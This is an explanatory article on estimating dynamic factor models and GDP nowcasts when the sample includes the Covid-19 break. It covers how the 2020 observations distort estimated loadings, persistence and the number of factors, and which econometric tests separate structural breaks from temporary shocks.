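# Estimating factor models and forecasts across the Covid-19 break

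## How factor models produce nowcasts and forecasts, and what they assume

A factor model describes many time series in terms of a few unobserved common movements, called factors. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the method in 1904 to describe a person's cognitive abilities through one unobserved variable. Economists adapted it in the 1970s because employment, production, income and spending tend to rise and fall together over the business cycle. Central banks now use dynamic factor models, in which the factors depend on their own past values, to produce forecasts and nowcasts of the economy. A nowcast estimates GDP growth for the current quarter before any official figure exists.

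Nowcasts are in demand because official GDP figures come out late. The first figure appears about four weeks after the quarter ends in the United States and Britain, six in Japan and eight in Canada, according to *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023). Monthly figures on jobs, factories and shops come out sooner, and a factor model uses them to estimate GDP. The method has spread beyond rich countries. *Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya* (Danov, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) combines official monthly indicators with data on digital transactions.

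Economists estimate all these models from historical data and assume that the relations among the series are stable. The 2020 data departed so far from earlier patterns that the New York Fed suspended its weekly nowcast in September 2021 and resumed it only in September 2023, with a different model. Anyone who estimates a factor model today has those months in the sample. How to handle them depends on which part of the model they affect, so this section describes the parts first.

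### The equation

The core of the model is one line:

Xᵢₜ = λᵢ′Fₜ + eᵢₜ

Xᵢₜ is the value of series i in month t. Fₜ is the list of factors in that month, usually fewer than ten. λᵢ is the list of loadings of series i, one for each factor, and λᵢ′Fₜ is the sum of each loading times its factor. eᵢₜ is the idiosyncratic component, the part of the series that the factors do not explain.

An example model has one factor and four American series, each measured in standard deviations from its own average growth. The loadings, invented for this example, are 0.8 for payroll employment, 0.7 for industrial production, −0.6 for new claims for unemployment insurance (which rise in bad times) and 0.3 for spending in restaurants and hotels. In a month when the factor is −2, the common component of employment is 1.6 standard deviations below average, that of production 1.4 below, that of claims 1.2 above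 and that of restaurant and hotel spending 0.6 below. If production is actually 2.4 below average, the remaining shortfall of 1.0 belongs to its idiosyncratic component and might reflect, for example, a strike at carmakers.

The model fixes the proportions between these responses, so restaurants respond three-sevenths as much as factories in both mild and deep recessions. Much of the trouble with 2020 comes from this assumption.

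Factor models in use range from a few series to hundreds. The Philadelphia Fed's ADS index, which Diebold (2022) examines in *Real-Time Real Economic Activity*, extracts one factor from six indicators: weekly jobless claims, four monthly series and quarterly GDP. The New York Fed's model has 35 series and five factors.

A dynamic factor model adds a second line, for the movement of the factors over time:

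Fₜ = A Fₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The coefficients in A determine how long a boom or slump persists, and uₜ is the month's new shock, which in the standard version is normally distributed with constant variance. The idiosyncratic components often have similar equations.

Doubling a factor and halving all its loadings leaves the product λᵢ′Fₜ unchanged. The data therefore do not determine a factor's scale or sign or, when there are several factors, how to mix them. The analyst has to impose a convention. This matters whenever someone compares factors from two samples.

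### From raw series to a forecast

The analyst first makes the series stationary, so that their average and spread do not drift. Employment and GDP grow over the decades, so the analyst takes logarithms and then differences to get growth rates. Survey indices usually go in as they are, because respondents already report change since last month. Many analysts also screen for outliers. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19* (Ng, 2021) describes a common rule, under which analysts treat an observation as missing if it is more than ten interquartile ranges (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) from the series' median, then fill the gap with an estimate. Before the pandemic, this rule affected only a few observations, from the 2008 financial crisis.

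The analyst next standardises each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the result would depend on the choice of units, because series with large numbers would dominate the calculation. Stock and Watson (2025), in *Recovering from COVID*, standardise 128 monthly series on the US economy using only pre-pandemic means and standard deviations, so that pandemic data do not affect what counts as a normal month.

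Now the factors. Principal components analysis looks for the loadings and factors that make the squared idiosyncratic components as small as possible on average, that is, it minimises

(1/nT) Σᵢ Σₜ (Xᵢₜ − λᵢ′Fₜ)²

over n series and T months. The solution comes from the correlation matrix of the data, and each estimated factor is a weighted average of the series. Averaging works because idiosyncratic events cancel. A strike in one industry and a warm winter in another wash out across a hundred series, while the common movement survives. The method needs no assumption about how factors evolve from month to month. In its basic form it does need a complete table of data, and it produces no forecasts by itself.

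The Kalman filter estimates the factors one month at a time. It predicts the current factor from the previous estimate and the matrix A, then uses the loadings to predict every series. When a figure arrives, the filter adjusts the factor estimate by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction is large for a series with a strong loading and little noise of its own, and small for an erratic series. Where a figure is missing, the filter skips the correction and keeps the prediction. The Kalman smoother then works backward through the sample, using later months to revise the estimates for earlier ones.

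Those fractions are estimated from past data, so the results can look odd when the present is unlike the past. By 19 March 2020 new unemployment claims had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 million, a large move by historical standards, but the ADS index did not change. As Diebold explains, the smoother attributed the jump to measurement error, which was the optimal inference given the historical data but turned out to be wrong. The next claims figure, a week later, caused the index to fall sharply.

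The filter needs values for the loadings, A and the variances. *Dynamic Factor Models* (Doz and Fuleky, 2019) describes a two-step method. The first step estimates the loadings and provisional factors by principal components, then regresses those factors on their own past to get A. The second step runs the smoother once with these estimates. Repeating the cycle of estimation and smoothing until the fit stops improving gives maximum likelihood estimates, or something close to them.

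In a large panel, the choice between the two methods usually matters little. Ruiz and Poncela (2022), in *Factor Extraction in Dynamic Factor Models*, show that the Kalman estimate is a weighted average of the principal components estimate and past information. The past gets negligible weight unless the factors are close to non-stationary or the loadings are small relative to the noise. The Kalman filter's main advantage is that it handles missing data easily.

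Somebody also has to decide how many factors there are. An extra factor always improves the fit, so the usual information criterion, from Jushan Bai and Serena Ng in 2002, charges for it:

IC(r) = ln V(r) + r · g(n,T)

V(r) is the average squared residual with r factors, and g is a penalty that depends on the size of the panel. The analyst picks the r with the lowest score. In their 2025 paper, Stock and Watson found that one factor explained 13 percent of the variation in the pre-pandemic monthly data and three explained 25 percent. The criterion did not distinguish between two factors and three, and they chose three. Choosing the number of factors therefore involves some judgement even when the data are calm. According to Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, most successful nowcasting models use only one.

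The last step is a regression of the target on the factors:

yₜ₊ₕ = α + β′Fₜ + φ′wₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

Here y is the quantity to forecast, h is the number of periods ahead, Fₜ now stands for the estimated factors, and wₜ holds other predictors, typically past values of y. Putting the latest factors into the estimated equation gives the forecast. Another method is to forecast the factors h periods ahead with their own equation, then multiply by the target's loadings. The two methods are closely related, since the factor forecast is a function of the current factors and their recent past.

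### How monthly releases become a quarterly nowcast

In the middle of a quarter, the data have a ragged edge because the series end at different dates. Jobless claims run to last week, surveys to this month, industrial production perhaps to the month before last, and GDP to the previous quarter. The Kalman filter handles these gaps as described, but the model still has to link the monthly series to quarterly GDP.

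The standard solution treats GDP as a monthly series that nobody observes month by month. Each month has its own unobserved GDP growth rate, with a loading on the factors like any other series, and the official quarterly figure is a weighted sum of these rates. For the second quarter, up to a constant of scale,

quarterly growth ≈ June + 2 × May + 3 × April + 2 × March + February

Growth in April raises the level of output in all three months of the quarter, so it counts three times, while growth in June raises output only in June and counts once. Growth in February and March also counts because second-quarter output is compared with the average level of the first quarter. Once the model includes this weighted sum of monthly growth rates, the filter can estimate quarterly GDP on any day from the data available so far.

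Each release then changes the nowcast only through its surprise:

revision = Σ weight × (published figure − expected figure)

Economists call the term in brackets the news. Even a very bad employment report leaves the nowcast unchanged if the model predicted it. The weights depend on the loadings, the noise in each series and the timing of the release. On 7 July 2023, the New York Fed nowcast fell by 0.6 percentage points from the week before because manufacturing surveys and foreign trade data were worse than the model had predicted. Older methods, which regress GDP on one or a few indicators at a time, cannot break down revisions this way because they do not forecast each indicator from everything else already known.

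Surveys are vague, but they carry weight in nowcasts because they come out early. By mid-April 2020, when almost no production or sales data had appeared, the nowcasts that Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues ran for seven advanced economies were already close to a double-digit contraction, at annual rates, for the second quarter. Their nowcasts had the direction of the collapse right, but the same economists add that their models, which are linear with normal shocks, are poorly equipped to fit such an event. At the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, nowcasts with expert judgement did substantially better than the factor model during the Covid period.

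### What has to stay constant

The procedure leans on five assumptions, and different steps use different ones.

| Assumption | Where the procedure uses it |
|---|---|
| Each series has a constant mean and variance | Standardisation, which applies one mean and one standard deviation to the whole sample; the intercept of the forecasting regression |
| Loadings are constant | Principal components and the Kalman filter, which use one set of λᵢ for all months; the weights on news |
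| Factor dynamics are constant | The prediction step of the Kalman filter; every forecast beyond the last data point. Principal components do not need it |
| The number of factors is fixed | The information criterion, and through it every later step |
| Shocks have a stable size and no extreme tails | The squared errors in principal components and regression; the Kalman filter's split of a surprise between factor and noise; probability bands around a forecast |

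Doz and Fuleky note that the main estimators still converge on the right factors in large samples when the shocks are not normal. But in the samples economists have, an extreme month can carry a lot of weight because deviations are squared. Ng calculates that without any adjustment the main US activity factor would stand 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 crisis. Since 19 squared is 361, that one month counts for as much in a sum of squares as thirty years of ordinary months.

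None of the five assumptions held exactly before 2020 either. Average US growth drifted down in the early 2000s, so *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives GDP a slowly moving trend. The business cycle became much less volatile during Alan Greenspan's years at the Federal Reserve. In Britain, even the number of factors has changed. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021) applies a Bai–Ng criterion to a panel of 112 series and finds two factors from 2009 to 2015, then four until 2020, then seven, nine and eight. Economists could tolerate the departures before 2020 because they were slow or small.

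Factor models could also accommodate the 2008 recession, for a better reason. Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, fitted a dynamic factor model to 200 variables and concluded that the recession's shocks were larger versions of earlier ones, and that the economy responded to them in a historically predictable way. According to Econbrowser's *Disentangling the channels of the 2007-2009 recession*, their tests did not reject stable relations for most of the 198 series they examined; the exceptions included commodity prices and the duration of unemployment. In the notation above, uₜ was very large while λᵢ and A changed little.

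### Four readings of 2020

Four readings of the data are possible, and each implies a different source of the problem. One treats the pandemic as a larger version of the 2008 crisis.

The pandemic figures may be outliers that are uninformative about how the economy behaves at other times. If so, an estimator should treat them as missing data. Measurement also suffered, because lockdowns forced face-to-face surveys to go remote and the huge swings in the data disrupted seasonal adjustment. Ng objects that extreme values can have economic content, which is lost if they are deleted.

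Alternatively, the shocks may have been of the usual kind but larger, with the variance of uₜ far above its old level for some months. In that case the loadings would still fix the proportions, so in the invented example restaurants should fall three-sevenths as far as factories. Services normally fall less than durable goods in a recession, but in 2020 services collapsed, while by June American purchases of durable goods were 9.4 percent above their February level. The 2025 paper by Stock and Watson finds that the pre-pandemic factors predicted too large a fall in goods spending and far too small a fall in services. Larger ordinary shocks therefore cannot fully explain the data, at least for a panel with that much sectoral detail, although the old factors did well for total employment and total consumption.

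A third possibility is that the loadings changed, so that from March 2020 restaurant spending responds more strongly to the same common movement. If the change lasts, it is a structural break, and estimates from the older data are out of date.

The fourth reading keeps the old loadings and adds a new factor:

Xᵢₜ = λᵢ′Fₜ + γᵢVₜ + eᵢₜ

Vₜ is zero before March 2020, and γᵢ is the response of series i to it. Ng calls Vₜ the virus factor and argues that Covid was a health event, not an economic shock, so the data stopped reflecting economic shocks alone. Stock and Watson (2025) use the same structure. They set aside a general break on the grounds that the virus did not change the basic behaviour behind the business cycle, since households still smooth their spending and firms still invest based on expectations.

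Changed loadings are hard to distinguish from a new factor. If the loading of series i shifts by δᵢ in March 2020, the equation gains a term δᵢFₜ from that month on, which looks just like a new factor that was zero before. A criterion for choosing the number of factors will tend to select extra ones in both cases. The jump in the number of factors estimated from the British data is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and a few enormous outliers could also have caused it. The two can be told apart over time, because a virus factor should fade while a lasting change in the loadings should not.

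An analyst can combine these approaches. The relaunched New York Fed model, for example, allows for outliers, lets the size of the shocks vary and includes a Covid factor that is active from March to September 2020.

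## Seeing what the pandemic months do to an existing model

An analyst with a working factor model can measure how 2020 affects it before deciding which of these readings is right. The analyst estimates the model on data to February 2020, estimates it again on a sample extended through the shock and the recovery, and compares the results. The effect varies a good deal between models, and even between factors in one model, so published results are only a rough guide to what analysts will find in their own models.

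### How large the 2020 observations are

Stock and Watson took the 128 standardised series of their 2025 paper, flipped the sign of those that rise in bad times, such as unemployment, and followed the percentiles of the whole group from month to month. The lowest points, in pre-pandemic standard deviations, were these:

| Position among the 128 series | 2007–2009 recession | Covid recession |
|---|---|---|
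| Median | −1.2 | −3.9 |
| 25th percentile | −2.4 | −19.0 |
| 5th percentile | −3.6 | −62.7 |

The median fell about three times as far as in the financial crisis, the 25th percentile eight times as far, and the 5th percentile seventeen times as far. If the pandemic had just been a larger version of the 2008 recession, these multiples should have been roughly equal.

The pandemic stands out much less in financial data. Ng's main financial factor reaches −4.71 in the pandemic, compared with −4.73 in October 2008 and −6.15 in October 1987. A model built on asset prices may therefore need no special treatment. The problem is in data on production, jobs and spending, where Ng's main factor is −19 in March 2020.

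Quarterly averaging shrinks the spikes, because part of the rebound falls in the same quarter as the collapse, but it does not remove them. *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) uses US quarterly data from 1996 to 2025, in which most series are more than three standard deviations from their mean in the Covid quarters. The median excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a normal distribution, is 7.7 in a panel of 29 series and 10.2 in a panel of 100.

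### Why the usual outlier rule falls short

Many analysts would expect their data cleaning to catch values like these. The common rule drops any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the series' median. *Nowcasting Economic Activity with Fat Tails and Outliers* (Hong, 2023) traces it to work by Stock and Watson from 2002. The interquartile range depends only on the middle half of the data, so a few extreme months hardly change the cut-off, whereas they would raise a cut-off based on standard deviations. For a normally distributed series, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so the cut-off is about 13.5 standard deviations from the median. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022) counts 79 observations beyond the cut-off, on 22 series, in a standard US database between March 1960 and December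 2014, which is fewer than one in a thousand.

In April 2020 alone, the rule flags 40 of the database's 126 series. Deleting them makes little difference. Hamilton and colleagues find that the first principal component still falls so far that earlier recessions are barely noticeable on a graph that includes 2020. Ng's activity factor is still 13 standard deviations below its mean after the adjustment.

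The rule fails because it is applied to each series separately. A series that fell by eight standard deviations stays in, and when dozens of such series fall together, principal components pick up the shared drop. Filling the gaps then brings back part of the collapse that the rule removed, because analysts usually replace a deleted value with the model's own prediction, the loading times the factor. They estimate the factor for April 2020 from the series that stayed in, so it also shows the collapse.

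The Chicago Fed's national activity index, which summarises dozens of monthly series in one number, used a stricter cut-off of six interquartile ranges before the pandemic. Its staff changed the procedure to deal with 2020, and the index still shows an unprecedented drop. Excluding large changes can also cause problems in ordinary times. The Philadelphia Fed used to exclude them from the data behind its indexes of current conditions in each state, but stopped because the practice had smoothed out or weakened some turning points. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Changes to Methodology* (2024), the decision was part of a longer-term project and took effect on 2 April 2020, just before the largest changes on record.

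How extreme 2020 looks depends partly on how the data are transformed. It looks most extreme in monthly growth rates. Hamilton and colleagues instead use the errors of two-year-ahead forecasts, and by that measure only two series exceed the cut-off in April 2020: new unemployment claims and the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks.

### What one month can do to sixty years of data

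If a series has mean zero, variance one and 720 months of data, the length of Ng's pre-pandemic sample, its squared values sum to 720. Adding one month at −19 raises the sum by 361 to 1,081. Dividing by 721 months gives a variance of about 1.5.

Suppose another series is uncorrelated with this one over the first 720 months but has the same −19 in the final month. The products of the two series sum to zero without that month and to 361 with it, so that month alone raises their correlation from zero to 361/1,081, or 0.33.

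Persistence suffers more, because the collapse was so short. The usual estimate of persistence regresses each month's value on the value of the month before:

persistence = Σ xₜxₜ₋₁ / Σ x²ₜ₋₁

If true persistence is 0.9, the 720 ordinary months contribute about 648 to the numerator and 720 to the denominator. Suppose the month at −19 comes next, followed by a rebound to +5 and then a return to ordinary values. The product of −19 and +5 subtracts 95 from the numerator, and their squares add 386 to the denominator. Ignoring the small products of the two extreme months with their ordinary neighbours, the estimate is 553/1,106, or 0.5. A larger rebound lowers the estimate further, to 0.2 if the rebound is +19 instead of +5.

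The estimated loadings change too. Restaurant spending had a loading of 0.3 in the previous section's invented example. Suppose that in one month the factor is −19 and restaurant spending is 40 standard deviations below average. Regressing restaurant spending on the factor over the whole sample then gives a loading of (0.3 × 720 + 19 × 40)/1,081, or about 0.9.

| Estimate | 720 ordinary months | With the pandemic added |
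|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −0.03 |
| Variance | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correlation between two unrelated series | 0 | 0.33 |
| Share of variance that the first component explains, 100 unrelated series | about 2% | 34% |
| Persistence (−19, then +5) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Loading of restaurant spending | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The mean hardly moves, so checking only averages will not reveal a problem, but the other changes matter for anyone who uses the model. A slump takes six and a half months to shrink by half when persistence is 0.9, but only one month when it is 0.5. With the lower value, the model will forecast an almost immediate return to normal from any future recession. With a loading of 0.9, it will also forecast that restaurants suffer more than factories, the reverse of what usually happens in a recession.

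In the row on 100 unrelated series, a single date causes the first component to explain a third of all variation. A share that large would normally suggest a strong business cycle. In the quarterly panels mentioned above, which include 2020, the first component explains 44 percent of the variance of 29 series and 41 percent of the variance of 100. Some of that is surely a real cycle, but it is hard to know how much without repeating the calculation on data that stop in 2019.

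### Running the comparison

Both estimates should use the same vintage of the data, meaning figures downloaded on the same day. Otherwise ordinary revisions by the statistical offices would be mixed with the effect of the pandemic. The analyst should also keep the number of factors fixed at first, and can then check separately whether the information criterion selects more factors on the extended sample.

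A further run on the extended sample, without the few most extreme months, is also useful. If the estimates return to their old values, those months caused the change. If they do not, something may have changed permanently, or too few months were excluded. At this stage the run only helps locate the source of the change, so an analyst can use it without deciding that deleting those months is the right treatment.

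Means and variances are easy to compare series by series. If the series are standardised with full-sample statistics, every earlier value shrinks when the variance rises. If the variance rises from 1 to 1.5, a month that was four standard deviations below average is now 3.3 below, although its data haven't changed. Ng warns of such spurious revisions to pre-pandemic estimates. Repeating the comparison with pre-pandemic means and standard deviations shows how much of the difference comes from rescaling alone.

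Comparing the old loadings, estimated without the pandemic months, directly with the new ones can mislead, because the data do not determine the sign, scale or mixture of the factors. It is safer to compare the product of loadings and factors for each series, which does not depend on those conventions. Alternatively, the analyst can regress each old factor on all the new ones over the months to February 2020. A near-perfect fit means the new factors span the same movements as the old.

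Ng's results illustrate a good outcome. After the correction for the pandemic, five of the seven minor factors are almost perfectly correlated with their pre-pandemic versions, but for the fifth and sixth factors the correlation is below 0.8 in two of the three variants of the correction. Factors that explain little of the data are evidently fragile even when the correction works for the important ones, so the check has to cover every factor the forecasting equation uses.

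The effect on persistence can be worse in real data than in the invented example. *An extended score-driven dynamic factor model* (Artemova, van Dijk and Vladimirov, 2026) fits several models to US payroll employment, the unemployment rate, manufacturing hours and real personal income from January 1959 to December 2025. The standard model, with normal shocks of constant variance, gave a persistence of 0.02, so this month's factor is almost no help in predicting next month's. Models with changing volatility or heavy tails gave 0.9 or more on the same data. Because this compares models rather than samples, it does not prove what the standard model would have given in 2019. But a persistence of 0.02 is implausible for US business cycles, which last for years.

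Checking whether the pandemic months change the factor's estimated path before 2020 is perhaps the most telling test, since nothing that happened in 2020 can have altered earlier years. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani, 2025) uses 118 quarterly series to estimate how far GDP is above or below the level the economy can sustain. Ignoring the Covid shock changes the estimates throughout the sample, which begins in 2001, and not only in 2020 and 2021.

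Adding the pandemic months can change a model's estimates for earlier months in two ways. Re-estimating the parameters changes the estimates for every earlier month. The Kalman smoother also works backward from the end of the sample, so extreme values in March 2020 can alter the estimates for late 2019 even if the parameters stay the same. For this reason, Barigozzi and colleagues cut the smoother off at the start of 2020 in one step of their procedure. Running the smoother over the extended data with the old parameters shows the smoother's effect, and running it over the data to February 2020 with the new parameters shows the effect of re-estimation.

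The same test applies to shocks. Ng estimated a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several series from their own and each other's past, for unemployment and industrial production. On data from 1961 to 2019, an unexpected rise in unemployment led to hump-shaped responses in both series that peaked after eight months. Adding ten more months of data without adjustment made the responses generally larger and removed the hump. It also changed the estimated shocks for the years that both samples cover. The unemployment shocks from the two samples had a correlation of only 0.83, while the production shocks had a correlation of 0.95.

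A very extreme observation pulls the estimated line toward itself, so a model can have small residuals for 2020 even if it describes those months poorly. Hamilton and colleagues therefore calculate each month's forecast error from a regression that leaves that month out. An analyst can do the same with a factor model by applying the pre-2020 parameters to the 2020 data.

Parameter estimates normally change somewhat when the sample is extended. One way to judge whether the pandemic changes them unusually is to repeat the exercise around 2008, estimating the model on data through the middle of that year and then through 2009. If the pandemic moves the parameters no more than the financial crisis did, the model may not need repair.

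### Faults in the data that look like economics

Part of what the comparison picks up is an artifact of the official figures. They show American consumer spending beginning to collapse in March 2020, a month before employment. Real consumer spending fell 6.6 percent in March and another 11 percent in April, while the unemployment rate rose only to 4.4 percent in March and then jumped to 14.8 percent in April.

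Stock and Watson attribute the apparent delay between the fall in spending and the fall in jobs to survey dates. The household survey behind the unemployment rate covers the week that contains the 12th of the month, and the employer survey covers the pay period that includes that date. In March 2020, the shutdowns were only starting at that point. Spending data typically cover the whole month, so they include the collapse in the second half. Weekly payroll records, unemployment claims and daily card spending show that jobs and spending fell together from the second half of March.

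A two-week gap makes no visible difference in ordinary times. In a sample that includes the pandemic, it could make a model estimate that spending leads employment by a month, because March and April 2020 outweigh decades of evidence on timing. An estimated lead that appears only in the extended sample is suspect, as is an extra factor that separates March from April.

Seasonal adjustment caused other problems. Statistical offices often divide the raw figure by a seasonal factor, which works well as long as the series stays near its usual level. Suppose the factor for a certain week is 0.9. The adjustment then adds about 22,000 to raw claims of 200,000, but about 670,000 to raw claims of 6 million. The second adjustment alone is larger than the highest weekly total of the financial crisis. A spike can also distort the seasonal factors, and therefore the adjusted figures for the same months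 in other years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its seasonal adjustment of state figures to limit this distortion, starting with its May 2020 report.

Other faults lasted longer. State offices fell behind on unemployment claims, which made the dates of the claims unreliable. Interviewers counted some people on temporary layoff as employed but absent from work. As late as December 2020, the national unemployment rate before seasonal adjustment might have been as high as 7.1 percent rather than the published 6.5 percent, according to the Philadelphia Fed's monthly index release (2021). The response rate to the household survey was about six percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The bank warned that its state indexes might have risen less than its model indicated.

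These errors are a particular problem for factor models because they do not cancel across series. In spring 2020 the same survey dates and adjustment method affected many series at once, and an error shared by many series looks like a factor. But measurement error can explain only a small part of the episode. Employment did fall, and the errors shift the timing of the fall by a few weeks and make its size less certain.

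### Two banks that stopped publishing

The Philadelphia Fed stopped publishing its state leading indexes early in the pandemic. The indexes predicted each state's economic growth over the next six months from current conditions, housing permits, new unemployment claims, manufacturing delivery times and the gap between long and short interest rates. The last release came out on 14 April 2020. In May, a St. Louis Fed notice, *Philadelphia Fed suspends release of state leading indexes* (2020), attributed the indefinite suspension to the pandemic's extreme impact on claims. The Philadelphia Fed's page, *State Leading Indexes*, explains that the standard method was not well suited to the jump in claims, and that the bank reconsidered in 2025 and decided to end the series.

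The pandemic data caused trouble before anyone had re-estimated much. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient. If 100,000 extra claims normally lower the growth forecast by a tenth of a percentage point (an invented figure), then 5 million extra claims lower it by five points, whether or not the old proportion still holds for changes that large. Even the New York Fed's later, more robust model has this weakness. In a reconstruction of 2020 by Almuzara and colleagues, the April jobs figures pushed its second-quarter nowcast to −143.1 percent at an annual rate, although output cannot fall by more than 100 percent.

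The New York Fed kept its original nowcast going for another year and a half. In its suspension notice of September 2021, which the Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever quoted at the time, it cited uncertainty about the pandemic and the resulting volatility in the data. The New York Fed (2023) cited the uncertainty again in its press release announcing the relaunch. Almuzara and colleagues explain more specifically that swings in many input series had made the model hard to estimate. Hong says the model produced implausible forecast paths and attributes them to its constant parameters.

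The old model probably made things worse by using only the most recent fifteen years of data. In a sample of 180 months, a single month at −19 raises the variance to 3, rather than 1.5, and gives two unrelated series a correlation of 0.67. Waiting would not have helped much, because the pandemic keeps its full weight in a fifteen-year window until 2035, whereas in a growing sample each new month slightly dilutes it. The new model uses all data since 1985.

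Re-estimation still moves the new nowcast more than it did before the pandemic. In the bank's reconstruction, parameter revisions account for 6.3 percent of the nowcast's total movement in 2017–2019 and 19 percent in 2021–2022, although these figures also include updates to the model's outlier estimates. Any institution can track the effect of parameter revisions by calculating its nowcast on the same data with the old and new parameters each time it re-estimates the model.

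The Philadelphia Fed never stopped publishing its other state indexes, the coincident indexes, which measure current conditions with a one-factor model. Its *State Coincident Indexes* page shows an update on 23 October 2026. These indexes use no claims data, and since 2021 the bank has excluded the 2020 observations when it estimates their weights each year.

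## Testing whether the loadings changed or the shock was temporary

The analyst has to re-estimate the model if the pandemic changed the loadings permanently. If the change was temporary, the old estimates are still right, and the analyst only has to keep the pandemic months from distorting them.

Mistaking a temporary shock for a lasting change in the loadings, or the reverse, can cause large errors. The restaurant series from the previous section has a loading of 0.3 in ordinary months but falls by 40 standard deviations in the one month when the factor is at −19. An analyst who assumes a lasting break and re-estimates on the 55 months from March 2020 to September 2024 gets a loading of (0.3 × 54 + 19 × 40)/(54 + 361), or about 1.9, although 0.3 is right for 54 of those months. If the loading had instead doubled to 0.6, an analyst who kept the old value would predict only half the true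 response from then on.

### How a break turns into extra factors

Suppose r factors drive the data, with loadings Λ₁ up to a certain date and Λ₂ after it. Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo (2014), in *Detecting big structural breaks in large factor models*, write the two periods as one equation:

Xₜ = Λ₁Fₜ + (Λ₂ − Λ₁)Gₜ + eₜ

Gₜ is zero up to the break and equal to Fₜ afterwards. The loadings in this equation never change, but it has up to 2r factors instead of r. Principal components analysis assumes constant loadings, so it estimates this version.

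Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, reach the same result through the covariance matrix of the common components. Over the whole sample it is

π Λ₁ΦΛ₁′ + (1 − π) Λ₂ΦΛ₂′

where π is the share of the sample before the break and Φ is the covariance matrix of the factors. Each term has r independent dimensions, so the sum can have 2r. With k breaks, the number can rise to (k + 1)r.

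The last formula assumes new loadings after every break. If the loadings return to Λ₁ when the pandemic ends, the sum still contains only Λ₁ and Λ₂, so the number of factors is at most 2r, the same bound as after a permanent change. Counting factors on the full sample therefore cannot show whether a change lasted.

Some changes in the loadings add no factor. If every loading doubles, the data look as if the loadings had stayed the same and the factor had become twice as volatile. More generally, if Λ₂ = Λ₁Z for some r × r matrix Z, then Λ₂Fₜ = Λ₁(ZFₜ), so the change is equivalent to keeping the old loadings and changing the covariance matrix of the factors from Φ to ZΦZ′. Econometricians call this a rotation, although Z can stretch the factors as well as mix them. Principal components fix the variance of the factors at one, so a more volatile factor shows up as larger loadings.

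Koo, Wong and Zhong (2024), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, split any change into two parts:

Λ₂ = Λ₁Z + W

W is the part of the new loadings that no rescaling or mixing of the old ones can reproduce, and only W adds factors. In the four-series example from the first section, the loadings were 0.8 for employment, 0.7 for production, −0.6 for unemployment claims and 0.3 for restaurants. If the restaurant loading rises to 1.2 and the others don't change, regressing the new loadings on the old gives Z = 1.17. W is then 0.85 for restaurants and between −0.14 and 0.10 for the other three. This split attributes part of the change to a 17 percent increase in the factor's volatility, although only one loading changed. In a panel of a hundred series, a change in one loading would barely affect Z.

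Koo and colleagues simulated 200 series with three true factors. The usual information criterion selected about six factors when only the loadings changed and three when only the variance of the factors changed. When both changed, the average number selected was between 4.2 and 5.5.

An extreme episode can strongly affect the estimated factors even if it is short, although the theory weights each period by its length and so implies that it should hardly count. Suppose the series move with five times their usual standard deviation for 34 months, from March 2020 to December 2022. Since 34 × 25 = 850, those months contribute as much to the sum of squares as 850 ordinary ones. If the rest of the sample is 720 ordinary months, they make up 4.5 percent of the sample but 54 percent of its sum of squares. If services and goods moved in unusual proportions during that time, principal components will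 need an extra factor to fit them, even if everything returned to normal in January 2023.

Small changes in loadings do much less harm, because they average out across many series. Chen and colleagues call a break small if it shrinks as the panel grows and big if it does not, and they show that only big breaks add factors. A big break still causes problems if the number of factors is fixed at r, because the estimated factors are then one mixture of the true factors before the break and a different mixture after it. A forecasting equation with constant coefficients can therefore be wrong for both periods.

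### What the main tests compare

Breitung and Eickmeier test one series at a time. They extract the factors from the full sample, then regress the series on those factors and on a copy of them set to zero before the suspected break. If the coefficients on the copy are clearly different from zero, the loadings of that series have changed. This is the Chow test, a standard check for a change in a regression, with estimated factors in place of observed ones. They prove that the estimation error in the factors does not matter if the panel is large enough. The journal version, Breitung and Eickmeier (2011), extends the test to unknown break dates.

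Testing each series separately shows where a change occurred. In euro-area data, Breitung and Eickmeier found breaks around the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 and the creation of the European Central Bank in 1999. These breaks were relatively frequent in series from Spain and Italy, where the need to converge was greatest.

The test can miss the break, though, if the analyst lets an information criterion choose the number of factors on the full sample, because the extra factors may already have absorbed it. The number should therefore come from a period without the suspected break. The result is also harder to interpret after an event that affected many series at once. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) points out that the null hypothesis is that all loadings are stable, even though the alternative concerns only one series. A rejection for restaurants could then partly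 reflect how changes in other series affected the estimated factors.

Chen and colleagues use the extra factors to test for a break. They choose the number of factors by applying the criterion to the full sample, regress the first estimated factor on the others, and test whether the coefficients change. With one true factor and a big break, for example, there are two estimated factors, both multiples of the true one. The first might be 2 times the second before the break and −½ times the second afterwards. The sign has to flip because principal components are uncorrelated over the full sample. If the break date is unknown, the analyst computes the statistic for every candidate date and takes the largest value. A failure to reject means there was no break, or only a small one.

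Han and Inoue (2015), in *Tests for parameter instability in dynamic factor models*, compare the variances and covariances of the estimated factors before and after the possible break date. With six estimated factors, this means comparing only 21 distinct numbers instead of hundreds of loadings. Chen and colleagues found that their approach and Han and Inoue's generally have a similar chance of detecting a real break (power), although their own did better with only 50 series and 50 periods.

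Tests on the estimated factors also react to a change in the factors' variance, which is a problem for 2020. In the simulations by Koo and colleagues, the Han–Inoue test rejected stability every time, even when only the variance had changed. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the rank of the factors' covariance matrix in each subsample. Each subsample requires fewer factors than the whole sample if the loadings broke, but the same number if only the variance changed.

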